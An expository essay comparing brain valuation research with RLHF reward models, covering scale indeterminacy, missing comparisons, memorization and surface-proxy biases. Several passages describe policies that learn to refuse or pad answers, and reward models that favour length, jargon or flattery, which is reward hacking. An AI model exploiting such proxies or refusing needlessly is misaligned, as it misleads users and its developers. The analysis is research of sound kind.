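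Their alternative is that people and animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal could strengthen whichever actions turn out better than expected until it always takes the third. Its tendencies to take the four actions would then be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would get as much juice as possible, but these tendencies don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third or that the second is better than the first. Hayden and Niv explain human errors in transfer tests the same way, since a person who has learned to pick an option in one context may keep picking it in another.

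Damage to OFC has mixed effects, which weakens the claim that this region carries the scale. Barack (2025) reviews the evidence in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*. Monkeys with OFC damage are as good as other monkeys at learning which objects lead to food, which is surprising if the region stores values. But they have trouble when a value changes. After eating their fill of a favorite food, healthy monkeys switch to objects that lead to a different food, while monkeys with damage to the central part of OFC tend to keep choosing the old ones.

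Some neuroscientists conclude that OFC represents the animal's current situation, and that value is only one part of this. On this view, a monkey with OFC damage is slow to adapt when two objects swap rewards because it doesn't register that the situation has changed. But monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones on a task that required them to keep track of an unmarked change of strategy, choosing from one group of pictures four times and then from another.

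### Sripada's reply

Sripada replies that the argument about direct learning overlooks how the tendencies were learned. To strengthen the better actions, the learner needs a signal of how well each attempt went. If some attempts bring food and others bring safety, that signal has to combine the two. The learner therefore uses a common currency while learning, even if it doesn't use one when it acts.

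Sripada makes a similar argument about shortcuts. He concedes that someone who rents the cheapest apartment hasn't computed the value of each one, but argues that the renter had to decide that looking only at price was good enough. In his view, people make such decisions by weighing a strategy's accuracy against the time and effort it takes. In one set of experiments, people planned more carefully when more money was at stake, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. If people simply tried harder for bigger prizes, they would have planned more carefully in the other tasks too.

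Some critics argue that context effects rule out a common currency, because a fixed scale can't produce preferences that change with the available options. Sripada replies that this is a problem only for the claim that one scale describes people's choices. If the brain builds up values over time, context can affect the process. Suppose an employer is considering two similar candidates with good personalities and a third with a better work ethic. When the employer's attention turns to work ethic, only the third candidate gains value. When it turns to personality, the other two gain value and chance decides between them, so each reduces how often the other is chosen, as "cat" and "feline" did.

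The two sides disagree less than their titles imply. Hayden and Niv accept that a learner has to add up different kinds of reward, and Sripada accepts that people often choose without valuing each option. They still disagree about how often people compute those values, and Sripada calls the evidence "certainly not decisive." Sripada's version is harder to test, because value could play a role in learning, in choosing a strategy or in the final choice, and a study that finds no sign of it at one stage doesn't rule it out at the others. Sripada responds that each of these is a specific hypothesis that experiments could overturn. The claim that a single brain region carries the scale remains the least secure of the three, and Sripada's reply doesn't depend on it.

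### The constant that training can't see

RLHF is a clear case of a scale that matters only during learning, because the finished chatbot writes its responses without the reward model. The reward model computes a single number by design, but it is still unclear whether the numbers it gives to unlike things can be compared.

For responses to different prompts, the usual training data can't guarantee it. Take any reward model, with r(x, y) as its score for response y to prompt x. Now pick any number c(x) for each prompt and add it to every score for that prompt:

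r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. If the annotator preferred response A to response B, the difference between the new scores is

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley-Terry loss for two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore doesn't change the total loss. Each prompt can have any constant, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 constants undetermined.

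Suppose a reward model gives two poems scores of 2 and 1 and two computer programs scores of 5 and 4. A second model that gives the poems 12 and 11 and the programs the same scores as before would fit the data equally well. The first model seems to rate the programs above the poems and the second seems to do the reverse, but no annotator has said which are better.

The constants don't affect the ideal result of RLHF training, in which each response's probability is multiplied by e^(βr) and the probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the probability of every response to that prompt by the same factor, e^(βc(x)), which the scaling cancels. But the constants matter if a developer compares scores across prompts. A developer who keeps only responses that score above 4 would keep only programs with the first model, but would keep both poems with the second.

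In practice, a reward model scores every prompt with the same weights, so the constant for each prompt depends on the model's starting point and what it learned from other pairs. These constants may be sensible, but the loss doesn't constrain them. Developers can avoid this problem by using regression, which *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) mentions as an alternative to the pairwise loss. If a model learns to predict ratings of single responses, adding a constant to its scores makes its predictions worse. The scores are then as comparable as the ratings, which may not be very comparable if people grade poems more generously than programs.

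### When a 3 beats an 8

Missing comparisons can do more harm when they involve responses to the same prompt, because the policy must choose between them. Suppose four responses to a prompt have true qualities of 9, 8, 3 and 2. Annotators compare the 9 with the 8 and the 3 with the 2, but never compare responses across the two pairs. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so in each pair they choose the better response 73% of the time. Suppose the reward model learns a separate score for each response.

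To fit the choices, the 9 must score 1 point more than the 8, and the 3 must score 1 point more than the 2. If m is the midpoint of a pair's scores, the scores are m + 0.5 and m − 0.5, and every value of m fits the data equally well.

Something other than the data therefore has to determine m, and in training this is usually a pull toward small scores. Developers often add a penalty on large values. If the penalty is the sum of the squared scores, each pair contributes (m + 0.5)² + (m − 0.5)², or 2m² + 0.5, which is smallest when m is 0. Without a penalty, m is still 0 if all the scores start at 0, because each training step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one by the same amount, leaving their midpoint unchanged.

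| True quality | Score after comparisons within pairs | Score if annotators also compare the 8 with the 3 | Value under range normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 0 |

The reward model makes no mistakes on the pairs it was trained on, but it scores the 3 a full point above the 8. It therefore predicts that people will prefer the 3 in 73% of comparisons, when they would actually prefer the 8 more than 99% of the time.

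Such gaps are easy to create by accident. Annotators might compare good answers with slightly better ones, and curt refusals with polite ones, but rarely compare an answer with a refusal. A reward model of this simple kind would score a polite refusal above a good answer that usually lost to a better one, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to refuse.

The error looks like the one people make in transfer tests, where they choose the best option from a poor set over the worst option from a good set. Range normalization gives the same order, as the last column shows. But people in those experiments had seen how many points each option gave, so they had the information they needed and lost it by rescaling. The reward model never had that information, because nobody compared the two pairs. Since it hasn't rescaled anything, making it rescale less would not help.

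### What repairs the scale

The direct remedy is to collect the missing comparisons. If annotators also compare the 8 with the 3 often enough to show that the gap is 5, all the scores are determined, as the third column of the table shows. In general, each separate group of items needs at least one link to the rest. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal condition from earlier work, which is that the Bradley-Terry model can recover the scores of a fixed set of items, apart from one constant added to all of them, if the comparisons connect every item to every other through chains of wins in both directions. Wins in one direction settle the order but not the size of the gap. If annotators choose the 8 over the 3 every time, a gap of 10 fits their choices better than a gap of 5, and a gap of 20 fits better still.

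Real reward models can also avoid this problem because they score responses by their features instead of learning a separate score for each one. Suppose quality is the number of correct facts, and the four responses contain 9, 8, 3 and 2 of them. A model that gives one point per correct fact fits both pairs. It also scores the response with 8 facts five points above the one with 3, although no annotator compared them, because what it learned about facts in one pair applies to the other.

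This works only if the feature appears in both groups and is worth the same in each. If annotators reward rhyme in poems and passing tests in programs, the model can learn both preferences without learning how much rhyme is worth a passed test. Kaufmann and colleagues use almost the same example, writing that if a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, "cross-domain utility comparison is not grounded." A feature that both responses in a pair always share, such as the topic of the prompt, doesn't help either, because it cancels as the constant does.

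A shared feature can also be the wrong one. Suppose the 9 and the 8 are 200 and 100 words long, and the 3 and the 2 are 400 and 300 words long. Giving one point per hundred words fits both pairs as well as counting facts does. This puts all four responses on one scale, but the scale measures length, so the good responses score 2 and 1 while the bad ones score 4 and 3, and both bad responses beat both good ones.

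Kaufmann and colleagues focus mainly on the size of the gaps, which a common currency needs as well. Bradley-Terry training can learn this from how often people choose each option, but most preference datasets record only one choice per pair, which doesn't show whether the preference was strong or slight. Their method, ResponseRank, adds a second signal, such as how many annotators agreed or how quickly they answered. It ranks the comparisons by this signal and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the stronger preferences. With annotator agreement as the signal, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on unfamiliar data, rose by 3.0 percentage points. Response times didn't help, possibly because they included time annotators spent filling in other questions.

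ResponseRank can make a gap between two poems comparable with a gap between two programs. But it uses only differences, so the constant for each prompt still cancels, and Kaufmann and colleagues say their method shares this limitation with the Bradley-Terry model. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of importance, since annotators may agree almost unanimously about a typing error and split over a subtle mistake in medical advice.

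### Value signals inside language models

A reward model outputs a score, but researchers have also looked for signals of value inside language models not trained to give scores. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports a small set of "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons." A neuron here is one number in the list that a layer of the network passes to the next. The paper defines value as the probability that the model will answer the current question correctly.

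They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict this probability from all the neurons in a layer. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. With less than 1% of the neurons left, the probe predicted about as well as it had with all of them. These remaining neurons are the value neurons.

One measure of how well the probe predicts is the chance that it gives a higher prediction to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Before the model started to answer, the probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, with the number of neurons chosen to give the best result. Predicting from the question's length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the probe on both sets. After the model had finished its answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

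Xu and colleagues tested whether the network uses these neurons by setting the top 1% in one early layer to zero. The table shows the effect on one model with 7 billion parameters.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy with value neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math (MATH500) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science reasoning (ARC) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
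| Factual recall (EntityQuestions) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on the competition math. The value neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but it is less clear that they matter because they represent value, since removing anything that long chains of reasoning depend on could produce the same results. Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different answers might pick different neurons, and that some of the chosen neurons may matter because their activity is unusually large.

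The dopamine neurons in the language models are named after brain cells that signal reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The model neurons track how much each paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer. At each step, Xu and colleagues had a model write four possible next paragraphs and kept the one that a probe for these neurons scored highest. With this method, accuracy on competition math averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 67.3% for the best of seven alternatives.

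The names imply a closer match to the brain than the experiments establish. Value neurons in neuroscience respond to how much an option is worth to the animal, while the neurons in the language models respond to how likely the model is to succeed. These can differ, since a chess player can be sure of winning a game she doesn't care about. Xu and colleagues say the names are analogies and don't establish a biological correspondence.

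The results also don't show a common currency. The sets of value neurons for math and science questions overlap more than chance would predict, and a probe trained on competition math also works on school math. But the reward in each case is a correct answer, just as the reward for both tones and checkerboards was money. Xu and colleagues didn't test open-ended writing, where a model would have to weigh accuracy against other qualities, such as kindness.

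They didn't study reward models either, but one finding may apply to them. They compared the top 1% of neurons in a language model before and after reinforcement learning. About 28% of the neurons in either set were in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Some of these signals therefore seem to exist before any training on rewards. A reward model might inherit them and give higher scores to responses that look likely to be correct. Researchers could check this by running the same probes on a language model and on the reward model built from it.

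### Has anyone compared a reward model with a brain?

Searches of preprints and the biomedical literature from 2024 onward found no study that directly compares the signals inside a reward model with human value signals.

The closest work compares brains with other kinds of model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers used each model's internal activations to predict fMRI activity in each brain region of 94 people, who each made 300 choices in a two-stage decision task. Centaur's predictions were consistently better than the original Llama's, although Centaur wasn't trained on brain data. *Reason to Play* (2026) makes a similar comparison between seven reasoning models and people playing games.

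Centaur suggests that training on human choices can make a network more like a brain, which is encouraging for reward models because they also learn from human choices. But Centaur learned to predict what people do in a task, while a reward model learns which of two texts people prefer. The analysis also covered the whole brain and all of the model's internal activity, so a network could score well by representing the stages of the task or the person's last choice, without representing value.

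With existing methods, researchers could scan people while they read and bid on responses, score the same responses with a reward model, and test whether the scores predict activity in vmPFC. A simple correlation would prove little, because both the scores and the brain activity should rise with anything that people like. The researchers would have to control for length, reading time and attention. They would also have to separate a response's value from the decision to choose it, which the control task of Dang and colleagues suggests is difficult in vmPFC. To test for a common currency, they could fit the relation between scores and brain activity on responses about recipes and see whether it still holds for legal advice.

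They would also have to decide which brain regions to record from. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* proposes recording from the ventral striatum, vmPFC, OFC, amygdala and insula at the same time to capture the full range of human valuation. A single score could match activity in one of these regions but not in the others.

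## How people value options they have never met

In most of the experiments described so far, people chose between things they already knew, such as snacks or symbols whose payoffs they had seen many times. Everyday choices are often less familiar. In an article for the University of Oxford, the neuroscientist Alessandro Bongioanni recalls a first visit to a Thai restaurant, where every dish on the menu was new. Bongioanni knew beef and oysters, and so guessed that fried beef in oyster sauce would be better than chicken in coconut soup.

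The beef was a novel option, meaning one that a person has never experienced and must value from its parts or features. How hard this is depends on what is new. Sometimes only the combination is new, as with beef and oyster sauce. Sometimes the item is new but has familiar features, as when a shopper reads the sugar content of an unfamiliar cereal bar. Occasionally an item has almost nothing in common with anything the person knows, as when someone born without a sense of smell tries to work out what a perfume's scent would be worth to her. Researchers have mostly studied the first two cases.

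### Valuing the parts

The usual explanation of how people do this is attribute integration. A person assigns a value to each attribute of an option and then combines those values into one. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

value of an option = w_1·a_1 + w_2·a_2 + … + w_n·a_n

Here a_1 is how much of the first attribute the option has, and w_1 is how much the person values each unit of it. Suppose a gram of sugar in a snack is worth 5 cents to someone and a gram of fat is worth 3 cents. A bar with 20 grams of sugar and 10 grams of fat is worth $1.30 to her, whether or not she has ever eaten one. The rule also greatly reduces how much a person has to learn, because someone who knows what ten breads and ten fillings are worth to her can value 100 sandwiches from those 20 numbers.

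The last layer of a reward model also computes a weighted sum. But its inputs can already represent combinations of features, so the model as a whole isn't limited to adding up simple attributes.

Monkeys seem to value food in roughly this way. In *Preferences for nutrients and sensory food qualities identify biological sources*, the values each monkey placed on nutrients predicted its choices across sessions and flavors. Each monkey traded off nutrients against the quantity of food in its own way. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that the brain values visual art by weighting and combining simple and complex visual features, which would let a viewer value a painting she has never seen before.

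An attribute can affect how much people value an option even if they aren't aware of it. Zhang and Coppin (2018), in *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, describe studies in which vmPFC activity tracked a food's caloric density even though participants couldn't estimate its calories correctly.

A weighted sum of attributes can't describe every preference. Suppose an object is red or blue and also round or square. A red round object and a blue square one are worth $1 each, and the other two kinds are worth nothing. The two valuable objects are worth $2 together, and the two worthless ones $0. But each pair has one red object, one blue, one round and one square, so any weighted sum would give both pairs the same total, because it can't account for value that depends on the combination of color and shape.

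Vaidya and Fellows report that patients with damage to vmPFC and OFC chose correctly between made-up objects when they could add up the values of the parts, but not when an object's value depended on a conjunction of two attributes. This difficulty could explain why such patients gave less weight than other people did to the emotion in a painting, but about the same weight to its visual balance. To judge emotion, a viewer may have to combine the figures' expressions with what is happening in the scene.

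In *Activation and disruption of a neural mechanism for novel choice in monkeys*, Bongioanni, Folloni and colleagues (2021) had monkeys choose between patterns of colored dots. The color showed how much juice was on offer, and the number of dots showed the probability of getting it. To get the most juice, an animal should multiply the two, so three drops with a 60% chance are worth 1.8 drops. The monkeys knew some combinations of color and number well, but they also made sensible choices between combinations they had never seen.

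When the researchers used ultrasound to disrupt a small area of medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, the monkeys valued new options differently. Disrupting neighboring tissue did not have this effect. OFC held values for specific objects. This difference between the regions may explain why studies of monkeys had emphasized OFC while scans of people had emphasized medial frontal cortex. The monkeys had usually trained on the same few options for months, while the people had usually made new choices.

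The medial frontal signal also resembled the code the brain uses for physical space. As *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* explains, a grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a triangular grid. In the monkeys, combinations of color and number took the role of places. If the brain arranges options by their features in this way, a new option has a position among familiar ones before the animal has tried it.

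### Imagining tea-jelly

Zhang and Coppin review a 2013 fMRI experiment that looked for signs that people value a new combination of foods by recalling what the familiar parts taste like, rather than only adding up attributes from a list of facts. The researchers created 13 combinations of familiar foods, including tea-jelly and a raspberry and avocado smoothie, and showed them to 19 people, who could not taste or smell them.

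The experiment relied on repetition suppression, the tendency of neurons to respond less when the same information is repeated. *Repetition suppression* (Barron, Garvert and Behrens, 2016) explains that two foods can produce equally strong fMRI signals by activating different neurons in the same region. But if the signal for one food is weaker when it comes just after the other, the two probably activate some of the same neurons.

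Each participant tasted the ingredients of two combinations separately and learned to associate every food with abstract shapes. In the scanner, they saw one shape at a time and imagined the food it stood for. The shapes ensured that any similarity between tea and tea-jelly came from what participants imagined, not what they saw.

Early in the experiment, tea-jelly produced a weaker response after tea than after an unrelated food such as avocado. This happened in the hippocampus, which people need to remember events, and in medial prefrontal cortex, which includes vmPFC. Medial prefrontal cortex also responded less to tea after jelly than after an unrelated food. This was probably because participants had recalled tea and jelly together when they imagined the dessert, which linked the two memories. The link was stronger in people who valued the new combinations more highly, but it did not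 depend on how much they valued the separate ingredients.

The effects were weaker later in the session, and also in a second group of 19 people who had tasted each combination once. So people seem to combine memories of a new food's parts only until they have imagined the food often enough or tasted it.

This is good evidence that imagining a new food activates memories of both its parts. The evidence that this happens during valuation is less direct, because the researchers measured repetition suppression while people imagined foods, not while they chose between them. In a separate task, the same people chose between the combinations, and activity in medial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of the one they picked. The groups were also small, and one comparison between tasters and non-tasters narrowly missed statistical significance. Barron and colleagues add that researchers still disagree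 about what causes repetition suppression, and that a region can inherit it from another region that sends it input.

The experiment also doesn't show that the imagined values were accurate. On average, people who had tasted the combinations used in the suppression task valued them about the same as people who hadn't. This is encouraging, but averages can be similar even when individual errors are large.

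*Affective forecasting in an orangutan* (Sauciuc, Persson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether choices about new mixtures are at least consistent. Ten people and one orangutan learned the tastes of four liquids (cherry, rhubarb and lemon juice, and diluted cider vinegar). They then chose between one of these and a mixture of two, in 24 different pairings. The second time they met a pairing, the people repeated their first choice in 71–92% of cases and the orangutan in 88%, whereas random choices would match 50% of the time. But someone who always avoided mixtures would be perfectly consistent without imagining any flavors. Participants also drank what they chose, so some mixtures were no longer new the second time.

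### What a bundle is worth

To study how people combine the values of parts, *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* asked 14 people to bid on single items and on bundles of two. The items were foods and other consumer goods, such as phone chargers and books. On each of three days, participants bid on 20 items and then on all 210 possible bundles of them, including pairs of the same item. They then made choices in an fMRI scanner, for a total of more than 900 trials per person.

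People usually bid less for a bundle than for its two items added together. The researchers described the bids with a linear formula:

value of bundle = 0.83 + 0.73 · (value of one item) + 0.73 · (value of the other)

Two items worth $4 each should therefore make a bundle worth $6.67, not $8. The discount varied with the kind of bundle, and the last column of the table shows the value each kind's formula gives for two $4 items.

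| Bundle | Slopes for the two items | Constant | Predicted bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two foods | 0.74, 0.77 | 1.07 | $7.11 |
| A food and another good | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.77 | $6.45 |
| Two non-food goods | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.70 | $5.90 |
| Two of the same item | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.98 | $5.86 |

The bigger discount for duplicates makes sense because a second phone charger is less useful than the first. Many of the pairs may also have been partial substitutes, as tea and coffee are. Shoppers' expectation of bundle discounts can't fully explain the result, since participants bid on each bundle separately and couldn't buy its items individually.

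The linear formula can't be quite right, because it values two $1 items at $2.29. Formulas whose discount grows with the items' value fit better, and the best-fitting one applied divisive normalization to the items' total value.

In the scanner, participants chose between a sum of money and either a single item or a bundle. The researchers trained decoders on item trials and tested them on bundle trials, and vice versa. In five regions of prefrontal cortex, mostly toward the side of the brain, the decoders transferred in both directions. In vmPFC and OFC, only the transfer from items to bundles was significant. No region seemed to handle only items or only bundles, so the brain appears to value a combination with much the same code it uses for the parts.

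The scale of that code changed with the kind of option, however. Activity in vmPFC followed an option's value relative to others of its kind more closely than its value in dollars. For example, $4 was above the average value of a single food ($3.34) but below that of a food bundle ($5.96). Items and bundles appeared in random order, so vmPFC must have changed scale from one trial to the next, rather than adapting slowly to recent rewards, as OFC neurons do.

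A rescaled value fitted vmPFC activity better than the difference between the option and the money offered as the alternative. That difference was a possible explanation because the money was also higher on bundle trials. The response to each extra dollar was weaker on bundle trials, as both the divisive rule and the range rule predict, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The study also can't show whether the rescaling leads to bad choices, because participants never chose between an item and a bundle, as they would in a transfer test. The sample of fourteen people is small, although the large number of trials makes each person's results more reliable. The bundles combined ordinary goods that participants had bid on before entering the scanner, so the study is strong evidence about how people combine known values but weaker evidence about how they value something for the first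 time.

### Why memory matters

If people build values from memories, they should find it harder to value an option when they can't retrieve those memories. Lebreton, Bertoux and colleagues (2013), in *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes*, tested this with rewards such as a Japanese meal or a jazz concert. In a pilot study, 15 people gave higher ratings to the options they had imagined in more detail.

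Another 20 people in a scanner chose between a reward available now and a better one available later. When the immediate reward had a picture and the later one had only a written description, the hippocampus was more active when people chose the later one. This did not happen when both rewards had pictures or both had only descriptions. So the hippocampus seems to matter for imagining a reward rather than for waiting in general.

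The direction of cause and effect is unclear in healthy people, who may imagine things in more detail because they like them. The researchers therefore tested people with Alzheimer's disease, which damages the hippocampus. Their first experiment suggested that these patients had particular trouble choosing later rewards they had to imagine, but the key comparison between groups was not significant. The effect was clear in a second experiment, which used only food and shorter delays, and tested 15 new patients and 15 healthy people. Alzheimer's disease also damages other regions, so these results can't isolate the role of the hippocampus.

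Damage to the hippocampus also affects choices between familiar things. Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, asked people to choose between pairs of candy bars and counted how often their choices were intransitive, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The three choices among any three bars can turn out in eight ways, two of which are intransitive, so random choices would be intransitive 25% of the time.

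| Group | Intransitive, candy bars | Intransitive, larger of two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 people with epilepsy and hippocampal damage | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| 30 people with epilepsy affecting other regions | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 healthy people | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The patients with hippocampal damage were still far from choosing at random. Among the 16 whose brain scans were available, those with more damage made more intransitive choices. Forgetting their earlier answers doesn't seem to be the reason, because everyone was more likely to be intransitive when the three choices were further apart, and this effect was no larger in these patients. A weakness of the study is that comparing numbers was much easier than choosing candy, so the patients might have had trouble with any difficult decision.

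In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) used a better-matched comparison. Six patients with amnesia chose between familiar foods and also judged whether a flickering cloud of dots was more blue or more yellow. They judged the dots as quickly and accurately as 14 healthy people. When choosing foods, they took almost twice as long as the healthy people, and their choices agreed less well with the values they had given the foods earlier. They still tended to choose the foods they had valued more, so they hadn't forgotten what they liked.

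These results are surprising if people look up a fixed value for each familiar food. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that people instead gather evidence from memory when a choice is close, perhaps by comparing how salty two snacks are. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* provides some support for this. The researchers updated the values over a series of choices, and the updated values explained people's decisions better than the original ones did. Activity in the vmPFC also tracked the updated values. Valuing a familiar option may therefore be less different from valuing a new one than it seems.

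### What a valuer needs, and where people fall short

To value new combinations and new items with known features, a valuer must be able to separate the attributes, combine them by a rule, and retrieve relevant memories. People can go wrong at any of these steps.

To separate attributes, a person must give each one the right share of credit for past rewards. Vaidya and Fellows describe a gambler who believes that a rattle in a slot machine predicts a jackpot, when the sound only comes from a loose screw. Conspicuous features make such mistakes more likely, because people and animals learn about them more easily and may then overlook other features. In one experiment, the researchers told participants which feature predicted reward, and it was not a conspicuous one. Patients with damage to the left lateral prefrontal cortex still tended to credit the more conspicuous features. The rattle is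 the gambler's surface proxy, and it would mislead the gambler most on a new machine, where the screw might be tight.

A rule for combining values can be right for some options and wrong for others. The 0.73 slopes describe random pairs of snacks and household goods. They would badly undervalue a pair of shoes, because a left shoe and a right shoe are worth little separately. Someone who has worn shoes knows this, but someone who encounters two unfamiliar items may not know whether they are substitutes, like tea and coffee, or useful only together, and she couldn't find out by using each one alone.

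Memories can mislead because the brain may retrieve one that is associated with an option but irrelevant to its value. Zhang and Coppin describe an experiment in which participants first saw pairs of neutral pictures. One picture from each pair then came with money, and some came with more than others. When participants later chose between the remaining pictures, which had never come with money, they preferred those that had been paired with the higher-paying pictures. This bias was stronger when the hippocampus had been more active while participants learned about the money. So the process that lets people extend values to new things can also make them value things because of irrelevant associations.

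Lebreton and colleagues found that people value an option more when they imagine it in detail. People may therefore undervalue a good option because its description is brief or because they have little experience to draw on.

This problem is greatest for an item unlike anything the person knows. Someone who has never smelled anything could learn which chemicals a perfume contains, but she would have no weights to put on them. She could ask other people or look at the price, but then she would be relying on their valuations. None of the experiments described here tested such an item. Even the strangest foods in the tea-jelly experiment had ingredients that participants had eaten before.

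## What reward models do with unfamiliar responses

A reward model has to score each new response by features that appeared in its training data. These may be features that people care about, such as correctness, or surface proxies, which correlate with preference in the training data but aren't the reason for it. For example, if annotators usually choose longer answers because those answers contain more useful facts, length is a surface proxy for useful facts, and it stops working once a policy learns to pad its answers.

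### Surface proxies and context effects

Surface proxies and context effects are nearly opposite problems. In a context effect, the value of the same option changes with its surroundings. A reward model that relies on length gives long answers the same bonus whatever the user wants, so it is too insensitive to context. (Here the context is the task, not the menu.)

Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 words. One user asks for a detailed explanation of how vaccines work, and another asks for the boiling point of water and wants only the number. Each question has a 310-word response and a 10-word response. The model scores the longer response 3 points higher in both cases, so it predicts that people will prefer it 95% of the time. This prediction is right for the vaccine question but wrong for the boiling point question. A test that contained only questions like the first would not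 reveal the problem.

A correlation between length and score does not by itself show that a reward model relies on length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them explicitly, so a reward model that scored every response correctly might still give longer answers higher scores on average. To test whether a model uses length as a proxy, researchers have to change the length of a response while keeping its useful content the same, or change what the user wants, and check whether the scores change.

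### Simple rules and memorized exceptions

Reward models can also memorize individual comparisons, and the ones they have to memorize are a clue to the rules they apply everywhere else. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different random subsets of the same data. Every pair of responses was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. All of a user's comparisons stayed together, so those five models had seen nothing from that user. The researchers then calculated a score called counterfactual memorization from the probability that each model gave to the response the user had chosen:

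memorization of a pair = (average probability from the 20 models trained on it) − (average probability from the 5 models not trained on it)

Suppose a user preferred a one-word answer to a long one. If the 20 models trained on this pair give the one-word answer an average probability of 0.8 and the other five give it 0.3, the pair's memorization is 0.5. Those 20 models got it right only because they were trained on it. For a pair in which a long, helpful answer beat a refusal, the averages might be 0.95 and 0.9. Memorization is then only 0.05, because a general rule was enough to predict the preference.

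They did this for two datasets. In PRISM, the source of the question about the South African president, about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100, which gave 57,900 pairs. In the English part of Community Alignment, people in the United States and India picked the best of four responses, all written by the same language model, which gave 137,000 pairs. To see what the memorized pairs had in common, the researchers described each response by 84 features, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone. They then trained a small network to predict memorization from these features and from what the datasets recorded about users and models.

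The reward models memorized easy pairs more than hard ones. When a user strongly preferred one response, training on that pair made the models much better at predicting the choice, but the strength of a preference made little difference to their accuracy on pairs they hadn't seen. An ideal model would do the reverse, using general rules for the obvious cases and memory for the close ones. The Bradley-Terry loss may be partly responsible, because widening the gap between the two responses' rewards reduces the loss even when the preferred response already scores higher. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. For PRISM, the researchers also fed the size of each preference into the loss, which could have added to the effect, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where they didn't do this.

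Some of the memorization also came from quirks in how the datasets were built. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognize the styles of popular language models, so they had to memorize the cases where users preferred a response from a less popular one. In Community Alignment, the reward models memorized the choices of users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and they didn't differ from other users in their English or their topics. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as an artifact of data collection, but these users may have had different preferences.

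On pairs they hadn't seen, the reward models did well when the user had chosen the longer or more compliant response and badly when the user had chosen a shorter one or a refusal. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs were typically ones where the user chose a brief answer, sometimes a single word. So the models had learned a simple rule favoring longer or more compliant responses and had memorized exceptions to it, which don't help with new responses. The models also tended to get unseen pairs wrong when users preferred the response that accepted their framing without question, so they hadn't learned a general rule favoring that kind of agreement.

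These reward models were small, with 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted only about 2% as many parameters. They predicted 63% of unseen choices in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. The researchers trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy peaked after one, and the extra passes probably exaggerated memorization. When they repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the memorization scores correlated strongly with the original ones and the same groups of features mattered most. That is reassuring, but much larger models may behave differently. The analysis also finds only associations, so it can't establish causes.

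### From training data to bias

Researchers can test whether a feature itself changes a score by adding it to a response and leaving the rest alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. They then had it rewrite each result without the added feature, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three judge models.

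Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time about lists. People were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to score it higher (+0.36). Because the features came without any added substance, this is good evidence that the models were responding to the features themselves.

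All four reward models had been trained on the same collection of preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the features in 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one of the two responses contained a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

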